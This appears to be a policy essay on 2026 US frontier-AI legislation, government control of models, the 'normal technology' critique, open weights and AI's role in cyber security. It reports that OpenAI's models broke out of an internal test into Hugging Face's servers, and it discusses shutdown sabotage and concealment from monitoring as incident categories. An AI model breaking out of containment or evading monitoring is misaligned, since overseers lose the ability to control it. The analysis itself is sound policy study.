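Preemption of state laws has divided people who otherwise want regulation. The FRONTIER Act began in June as a draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft would have overridden state rules "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, and 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed its three-year freeze on such rules. The narrower version introduced in July barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed it at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

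On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published a revised summary under which federal rules would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but letting states keep laws that protect people more. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text by 29 November.

Technology companies want a single set of national rules. Their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions. The companies' better argument is that it can be hard to decide whether a state or federal law is more protective. For example, a state law might require incident reports within a day but cover fewer companies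 than the federal law. Courts could take years to decide, and developers would have to comply with both laws in the meantime.

### The Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later, but the act might not cover that breach.

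The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a covered company to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The company would have 15 days to report a covered incident, and Homeland Security could then order it to act. A company that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

OpenAI used two models in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

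| Test in the bill | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power worth more than $100 million | Very probably met | Very probably met |
| Developer offers it to third parties | Met | Not met |
| At least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year | Not met by this model alone | Not met by this model alone |
| Incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | Disputable | Disputable |

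OpenAI does not publish its training costs, but a frontier model can easily cost more than $100 million to train. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, slightly less than the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

The revenue test is harder to apply. A company must have earned $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, GPT-5.6 Sol does not meet the test, because OpenAI was not yet selling it in 2025. The law would then exempt every new model until at least the January after its release. If the phrase means all of a company's large models combined, OpenAI easily qualifies. Its duty to maintain a shutdown capability might then extend to the unreleased model, because the bill's requirement of having outside customers applies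 to the company as a whole, not to each model.

Even if OpenAI qualifies, the break-in would also have to count as an incident under the bill. The bill lists sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. These must occur outside structured testing, but OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation", as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

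Homeland Security could answer that the test ended when the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define, and OpenAI could claim that the whole episode was a structured test. The company could add that it had told the models to attack computer systems. The bill defines loss of control as pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend, and breaking into the wrong system may be an unwanted way of pursuing an intended goal.

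The exemption has a sensible purpose. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would test less if each result could lead to a shutdown order. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the breach by ending the exemption when a model acts on a system outside the test. Homeland Security could not make this change itself, because the bill lets it revise the definitions of covered companies and technology but not the definition of an incident.

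The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering the breach. It applies to internal use, and its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" with no exemption for tests. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. But the Commerce Department could have suspended the models only if it found an imminent risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion.

### Plans for 2027

Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and he is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Lieu will be House Democratic caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber.

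The party has not agreed on a single bill. CityNews lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules among the leading proposals. Members of Congress have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needs a new committee on AI. President Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a bill needs either his signature or many Republican votes. This favours proposals with sponsors from both parties over the ban.

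### Objections and replies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei explains at length how to make AI behave but never how to keep regulators from abusing their power. An official with the power to shut down a model could use it against a company that had displeased the president. Supporters reply that officials already have such power with fewer limits. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from everyone for a time. Both bills would at least define when officials may act and let companies go to court. The Kill Switch Act's safeguards are weaker, because an order has no set expiry date and stays in force while the company asks Homeland Security to reconsider.

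A regulator may also be too lenient. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would likewise hire their own verifiers. The bill requires verifiers to prove their independence and lets the government revoke their licences. Anthropic's earlier proposal would have had evaluators assigned to companies so that companies could not pick the most lenient one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, and neither measure addresses that concern. Even an honest evaluator with a poor test could approve a dangerous model.

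A legal minimum for safety matters most for the least careful company, which can undo everyone else's restraint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects companies to meet the minimum and then stop competing on safety. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes his warning of "a sort of false baseline of safety". That could happen, but car makers still advertise crash ratings well above what the law requires.

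The text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so its sponsors were already working on it before the disclosure. This counts against the concern, which Reason also reports, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The timing may also explain why the bill's wording fits the breach so badly.

Le Pogam adds that established companies will write rules only they can afford. The cost objection is weak here too, because the FRONTIER Act would require audits only of developers that had already spent at least $1 billion on AI. The October draft that Bullock criticises points to a different danger, that large companies will use their influence to weaken the rules for everyone.

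American law does not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. Audits, incident reports and reviews that let work continue would reduce that lead only slightly. Under the waiting period he proposes, a company could keep training and selling models, but its researchers would have to use the previous model instead of the newest one for two or three months in each generation. A full American pause could eliminate the lead within a year unless China paused too. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Supporters of a ban question whether the lead is worth protecting, because the first country to build a superintelligent system would gain no advantage over its rivals if nobody could control the system.

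## The case for government control over access to the strongest models

Under binding law, a developer that passed its audits could still sell to almost any customer. A third view treats the strongest models as strategic assets, closer to spy satellites than to office software. Its supporters want the government to see such a model first, decide who else may use it, and use it on the government's own terms. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a move towards this "custodial" approach in Executive Order 14409 and a memorandum on AI in the security agencies, both of which Trump issued in June 2026.

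The three demands can conflict. A German bank needs a strong model early to repair its software, but an export control could cut it off because it is a foreign customer.

### Defenders before attackers

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. If a bank needs 45 days to do this and attackers get the model on the same day as the bank, the bank is exposed for 45 days. If the bank gets the model 30 days before the attackers, it is exposed for only 15.

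The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence for this argument. According to R&D World, Mozilla used the model to fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Anthropic chose the partners, though, so the example supports early access for defenders more than government control. The argument for involving officials is that a developer may favour its large customers and may not know which water utility is most exposed. Executive Order 14409 directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help infrastructure operators and local governments get defensive AI tools, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026). The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of flaws.

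Under the order, officials get up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. This head start helps the bank only if officials pass on what they find.

An intelligence agency may prefer to keep a software flaw secret. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) controls which models the order covers, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and for years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling the company. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, after the NSA lost control of its hacking tool, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers in British hospitals. An agency with first use of a frontier model would have to decide whether to disclose many more flaws.

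### Denial to adversaries

America's lead over China is worth little if the Chinese military can rent the best American model through a front company, steal its weights, or copy its abilities by training another model on its outputs (distillation). The harm from helping an adversary is another externality. Developers also lack the intelligence agencies' knowledge of who is behind a front company.

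Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, says the government has many tools to control access to AI models, including limits on exports that would benefit hostile states and on foreign nationals' use of software (SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것*). A closed model is easier to withhold than a machine tool, which the seller cannot recall from a foreign factory. These controls do not restrict models that China already publishes. Michael is uneasy about the growing use of Chinese models in the United States and hopes that American open-weight models will displace them, but he concedes that no American open-weight model has reached the frontier.

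### Freedom of state use

Unlike a software company, an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights. Soldiers who have planned an operation around a model also need to know that its supplier won't switch it off halfway through. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance made officials take this possibility seriously.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a large customer for technology that it did not design and cannot replicate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he points out that the dispute left open who decides what counts as lawful use. If the executive branch decides alone, its promise to use models only lawfully does little to limit what it can do. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits.

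### The national security memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is mostly about the government's own use of AI. It applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a security role, and replaces a memorandum that President Biden issued in 2024.

| What agencies must do | Days allowed | What it means for developers |
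|---|---|---|
| Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons | 90 | New rules on how a major customer may use models |
| Plan secure computing sites and a range for testing AI | 90 | More models may run on government machines |
| Buy the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers | 120 | Faster sales, but less dependence on any one company |
| Offer companies help against theft and distillation | 120 | Shared intelligence, staff vetting and joint attack exercises for those that want them |
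| Draw up standard tests for AI in security work | 120 | More uniform requirements across agencies |

The deadlines fell on 3 September and 3 October. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public cannot read the whole policy.

Its most demanding clause tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to disable or degrade a system on which American forces depend. Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model, but the company keeps that capability as long as the model runs on its servers. Read literally, the clause would require the government to run its own copy. Nguyen reads it more loosely, as a ban on disabling or changing a system without approval. Even under that reading, a developer that found a dangerous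 fault might have to wait for permission to fix it. The shutdown requirement in the AI Kill Switch Act is compatible with the clause only if the government has a separate copy or military systems are exempt.

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Losing a contract would not hurt a large developer much. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four AI companies signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each, which is about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. But termination also applies to subcontracts, so a company could lose business with defence firms.

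The memorandum does not require developers to show the government unreleased models or to turn away other customers. The government's power over both comes from export law and the pressure behind the voluntary reviews.

### Encryption, atomic secrets and patents

*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael defends export controls on models by pointing to past limits on encryption. In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break one. Foreign firms sold stronger products, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Courts had also begun to treat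 source code as protected speech. The government lifted most of the limits in January 2000, though some review and reporting rules remain. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, which let attackers read supposedly secure connections.

Foreign programmers could write encryption software from published mathematics, but they can't rebuild a frontier model without a vast amount of computing power. Controls on models should therefore take longer to fail than encryption controls did. They also do more damage to existing customers, because an order against a model running on its developer's servers stops work that foreign customers already do with it, while an encryption control usually blocked a new sale.

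The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissile material and made information about designing atomic weapons and producing their fuel "restricted data". Such information is secret from the moment someone conceives it, even if that person is a private citizen working from public sources. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The courts have never settled whether Congress can make private ideas secret in this way. Private companies have been able to run reactors under licence since 1954, but the rules on restricted data are still in force.

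The main difference, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, is that the government started and ran the atomic project and understood the science. There were also no foreign customers to cut off in 1946. A bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium, which officials can count and guard, but someone who steals a model's weights can run them on chips rented by the hour.

Patent secrecy is the closest precedent for government control of privately owned models. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government funded none of the work. Each order lasts up to a year and is renewable, and more than 6,000 were in force in 2024. In 1978 the office imposed an order on Carl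 Nicolai and his partners, who had invented a voice scrambler, but lifted it about six months later after a public outcry.

The Act allows inventors to appeal and claim compensation, which would be a useful precedent for models. However, the Patent Office learns of an invention when its inventor applies for a patent, but a developer can sell a model without one. The compensation would also be far larger. If one model earned a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 30-day ban on it would cost the company up to $1.1 billion.

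### A government AI project

Some people think the government should build the strongest models itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would bring the leading companies into a joint project and their core researchers would work in a secure facility. He argued that start-ups could not protect their weights from Chinese spies and should not control a decisive weapon. He added that a secure American lead would leave time for work on safety. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire such AI first (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

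The administration compares its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, with the Manhattan Project. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), the mission has more than $5 billion in federal funding, and in July 2026 the Energy Department chose its first 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19. The projects apply AI to fields such as fusion and new materials, so the mission is a research programme rather than a takeover of frontier developers. Its budget is under one per cent of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases.

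*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a project like Aschenbrenner's would provoke rivals. China would feel threatened if the project succeeded, because the United States could then dominate it, or if the project lost control of what it built. China would therefore have a reason to act first by spying, sabotaging training runs or, in the extreme case, bombing data centres. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and expects it to deter both sides. It opposes a race for dominance, but still supports government efforts to deny others access to the technology by guarding weights and tracking advanced chips.

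Deterrence of this kind works only if each side can tell when the other is getting close. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better training method. The argument also applies to private companies, since China would have as much reason to fear a superintelligent system owned by OpenAI as one owned by the Pentagon. A government project might look more like preparation for war, but leaving the work to companies would not remove the threat.

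In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately accept a standoff called "mutually assured compute destruction". These policies would give up the secret lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect.

Other supporters of public ownership worry more about who owns the AI companies than about China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, would rather have the state act as a referee and provide places to test new tools. As a compromise, a government could hold a golden share in a company. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes proposals for such shares, which would let the government veto a company's decision,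 such as a release, when public safety was at risk, without having to run the company.

### Discretion, allies and domestic critics

The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that officials can take a model off the market without publishing their reasons or meeting a fixed standard, so the company has nothing to challenge in court. But Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another. Cato's objection is stronger for export controls because Congress exempted them from ordinary administrative review, though companies can still bring constitutional claims.

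Supporters reply that an emergency may not leave time for a hearing and that the evidence may be secret. Michael says the Commerce Department put Anthropic under export controls within two hours of the company's refusal to withdraw a model whose safeguards users had defeated. But the need for speed only justifies postponing the hearing. An order could take effect at once and lapse after a few weeks unless a judge, who can read secret evidence, agreed to extend it.

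Allies may also stop trusting a supplier that can cut them off overnight. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over the June restrictions, saying that losing access hurt its business (Mondaq (2026)). Foreign companies can switch to open-weight models, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese ones as the global default. Britain reacted similarly to atomic secrecy. Its scientists had helped to build the bomb, but the 1946 Act cut Britain off, so it built its own and tested it in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Supporters of control can answer that Washington could license trusted allies in advance. That would help the German bank only if it could count on keeping its licence when relations worsened.

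At home, Cato warns, an administration might use the same powers to punish a company for a model it considered "too woke". Michael has said he won't let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models while the company's moral principles are built into them. A customer has the right to choose a supplier on those grounds, but the government can also stop a company from selling to others. Supporters point out that the June memorandum forbids security agencies to use AI to censor speech or build in ideological bias. Under its final section, however, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

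## The case that the danger is overstated or lies in concentrated control

Supporters of binding law and of government control both assume that frontier models are dangerous enough to need special treatment. Some critics doubt this. They expect AI to change society over decades, and they think ordinary security, liability law and existing regulators can handle the risks. Other critics worry more that special treatment could leave a few companies and agencies in control of the technology.

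Someone can hold one of these two positions without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both lead many people to oppose limits on publishing models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that companies exaggerate what their models can do, asked the Senate in 2023 for a new agency to regulate them. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, suggests in *Slippery slop* that Congress consider both mandatory testing of advanced models and breaking up the largest AI companies.

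### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case that the danger is overstated in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean trivial. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Mounk, Narayanan says the transformation will take decades because so much has to go right before a better model produces a useful result.

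Their argument begins with those delays. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work. A better model speeds up only the first stage. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around them. The two give a recent example in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Nearly a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly anyone was using them, but use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The example also shows that adoption can speed up quickly when the barrier is only a menu in an app.

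A model's capability is what it can do when asked, and its power is what it can change in the world. As dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who fear superintelligence expect a more capable model to become more powerful almost automatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not. A model capable of transferring money can't move any until someone gives it access to an account. The bank can then cap each transfer and require a person to approve large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on the permissions and institutions around a model for safety. Hacking is the hard case for this argument, because a model that is good at it can gain access that nobody gave it.

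Slow adoption does not protect against criminals, who can use a new model the day they get it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). Their case on misuse depends on whether a new tool helps attackers or defenders more. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and attackers can download them free. Fuzzers still helped defenders more, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions can be painful, as in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline.

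### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose paying people who report flaws, improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and using AI to help test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures help no matter which model an attacker uses, whereas restricting models relies on a single barrier that a cheaper training method could break.

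Their May essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that the economic effects will be slow but thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harm that has not happened yet, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They rank voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and think it could give defenders time to prepare. The export controls that the Commerce Department put on two Anthropic models a month later have all three features. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model has the first two, but Congress would have to pass the act, and the developer could demand a hearing.

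They also recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Supporters of regulation can cite the same example, since the ordinary lawmaking process corrected the overreach and still produced a law.

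The best objection to the case for resilience is Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument that adoption is slow. Hospitals adopt new defences as slowly as they adopt anything else, and the pair point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. A hospital might need three years to replace its vulnerable systems, while an open-weight model matches a dangerous closed one after a year. The hospital would then be exposed for three years if the closed model were unrestricted, or two if it were perfectly restricted. It therefore needs restriction to shorten the danger and resilience to end it.

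Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They also concede that the US government has done little about resilience, which requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, while a president can act alone to restrict a company. Their preferred policy therefore depends on the government getting better at work it has so far neglected.

### Marcus on reliability

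In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed half the time at software tasks that take people at least 16 hours. ClawdBytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus told readers not to panic. He thinks succeeding half the time is a low bar. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, he adds that success at short software tasks does not amount to broad ability, and that some of the gains may come from adding symbolic tools, which follow explicit rules, rather than from larger models.

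The objection about reliability matters more to a hospital that wants to automate its billing than to a thief, who can try again. If each attempt at a break-in had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 97 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason and a failed attack can alert the victim. The objection about symbolic tools matters to researchers who want to know why models improve, but a victim is no safer if the attacker's model used such a tool.

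### How the predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor have made several claims that events can test, and Marcus has made some too.

| Prediction | Evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI's economic effects will be slow (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | In May 2026 US growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent | Has held |
| Calls for government power over models will keep growing (the same, May 2026) | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June | Has held |
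| Controlling AI is not particularly hard (the same, September 2025) | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test | Has not held in practice |
| Developers are nowhere close to recursive self-improvement (the same, 2025) | Models do part of the work of building their successors, under human direction | Looks too strong |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections (the same, 2025) | Expert forecasters still led in October 2025, by a shrinking margin | Unsettled |
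| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest (the same, 2025) | A model beat untrained people at this in a 2025 experiment | Weakened |
| Deep learning is "hitting a wall" (Marcus, March 2022) | ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and models have improved greatly since | Has not held |

In the persuasion experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid volunteers each tried to persuade people to give wrong quiz answers that would cost them money. The model succeeded more often than the volunteers, but a fair test of the prediction would use trained persuaders.

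Narayanan and Kapoor have claimed that controlling AI needs no scientific breakthrough. That could still be true after the breach at Hugging Face, if better isolation of the test network would have contained the agents. But OpenAI failed to contain its models even though it had plenty of money, expert staff and good reason to do so.

They have also qualified their view of recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the argument holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* lists an August essay by the pair on two case studies, which found that agents can't yet do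 open-ended AI research. But the qualification is a partial concession to Amodei, whose proposed speed limit is meant to prevent that discontinuity.

### Open weights as a check on power

The original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, links the two positions by warning that limiting who may have powerful models also concentrates power. Many people who share this worry want developers to publish their weights. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the business case in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing that companies need models they can adapt and run themselves without depending on one supplier. The export controls of June 2026 support his argument, because Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight, while a business running its own copy of an open-weight model could keep using it.

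Open weights also increase competition. Any company with enough computers can run a published model and sell access to it, which pushes the price towards the cost of running it. But users' independence from the developer is limited, because the developer may keep its next model private and leave them with an ageing one.

Advocates also value open-weight models because outside researchers can study the activity inside them, test them without the developer's permission, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. The developer of a closed model can change or retire the version that researchers studied. But weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, and developers often keep the training data private, so researchers cannot predict what a model will do from its published weights alone.

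The main objection is that nobody can recall published weights. In the externality example, one model in ten was dangerous and caused damage of 2,000. Suppose a developer notices the danger after a tenth of that damage. The developer can withdraw a closed model, which limits the damage to 200 and the expected loss to 20 per release. If the weights are public, the full damage follows and the expected loss is 200, so a mistake in testing does ten times as much damage. Fixes are also less effective, since an attacker has no reason to download the safer version.

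Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues responded to this kind of objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by asking critics to measure marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If an equally capable model is already public, a second one adds little danger. This is a good defence for developers that follow others, but not for the one that publishes a dangerous capability first. That developer could wait until defenders have repaired the flaws the model can find, though this would reduce the independence that advocates want.

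### Surveillance and secrecy

Civil-liberties groups worry most about what governments will do with the technology. A shortage of staff has always limited surveillance, because someone has to read what an agency collects. If a million people each wrote 1,500 words a day, reading it all at 250 words a minute would take 12,500 people working eight hours a day. A model could process the same text, about two billion tokens, for under $2,000 a day at the 87 cents per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for V4-Pro's output. The actual cost would probably be lower, since providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it produces.

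Such use is hard to challenge because people rarely know that an agency has searched their messages. In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the National Security Agency for records of how it uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls on models could also lead governments to decide which AI research people may publish.

Open weights do not solve this problem and could make it worse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to let an agency use it for mass surveillance, as Anthropic tried to do. An agency with its own copy of an open-weight model has no supplier that can refuse. Legal limits on surveillance, enforced by courts that can see the secret evidence, would apply whether the model was open or closed.

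### Regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call the result regulatory capture. An AI company could capture its regulator by writing standards that match what it already does, supporting a weak law that displaces stronger ones, or supplying the experts and information the regulator depends on. A company could do this without bad faith, because it can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the remedy that suits it.

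Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, welcomed the call but suspected an attempt to pre-empt government regulation. She asked who would choose the embedded evaluators and why an industry body should make decisions that affect everyone. Khan objected to letting developers coordinate a slowdown under an exemption from antitrust law. Companies that agree to delay new models can keep selling the old ones and save the cost of racing each other, so from outside, a safety agreement would look much like a cartel.

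Khan compares the industry's promises to Meta's efforts to govern itself from about 2018. Jury trials later showed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She wants officials to use existing law first, including product liability, negligence and consumer protection. Several judges have already let such cases against AI companies go past the first stage. Amodei's November plan addresses part of this criticism, but critics can still point to the weaker October draft that Anthropic supported.

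David Sacks also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, but he expected it to produce too much regulation, while Khan and Ramos expect too little. A bill's details help show which danger is greater. If it imposes high fixed costs on small developers, that would support Sacks. If it lets companies write their own standards, or removes state rules and puts little federal law in their place, that would support Khan and Ramos.

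Some remedies for concentration do not depend on how dangerous the models are. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market, which AI developers need. He compares them to railways that once carried 90 per cent of the coal in their region and faced price regulation as a result. Governments could require cloud companies to serve rival developers on equal terms, make it easier for customers to switch, or separate the cloud business from the AI business.

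Breaking up the developers themselves would be riskier. Each company would have less power, but voluntary restraint would be harder to sustain with more competitors, so mandatory testing would become more important.

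## How much commercial models change cyber attack and defence

Breaking into a well-known program used to take an expert weeks, and the scarcity of such experts protected a lot of badly written software. Commercial models now do much of this work for anyone with an account. The effect on security depends on whether attackers or defenders get the better tools first, and on how quickly fixes reach the computers that need them.

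### From flaw to repair

Attackers who find a flaw in software still have to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would forbid. Defenders who find one have to write a patch, a corrected piece of code, and then get users to install it. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it and so has had no time to fix it.

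A model can help both attackers and defenders because it can test its own suggestions. It reads the code, suggests where a mistake might be, runs the program to check, and drops the suggestion if nothing happens. It can do this without stopping across hundreds of programs. Trial and error suits both exploits and patches, since an exploit either works or fails and tests can show whether a patched program still runs. A model cannot do much about the obstacles to installing a patch. A hospital, for example, may have to take a scanner out of service or wait for the manufacturer to approve the new version.

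Suppose a software maker finds a flaw on day 0 and releases a patch on day 30, and most users have installed it by day 90. Suppose also that attackers can use the flaw as soon as they have an equally good model.

| Invented case | Attackers can use the flaw from | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get the model 60 days before the maker | Day −60 | 150 |
| Both get it on day 0 | Day 0 | 90 |
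| Attackers get it 60 days after the maker | Day 60 | 30 |
| The same, but attackers work out the flaw from the patch in two days | Day 32 | 58 |
| Both get it on day 0, and the maker writes the patch in one day | Day 0 | 61 |
| Both get it on day 0, and users install the patch within 15 days | Day 0 | 45 |

A 60-day head start removes two-thirds of the exposure, but nearly half of that benefit disappears if attackers study the patch. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what the maker changed, which takes less skill than finding the flaw from scratch. Faster installation helps more than faster patching in this example, although AI companies mostly advertise the patching.

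### The British network tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well frontier models can carry out cyber attacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for people or models to attack. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

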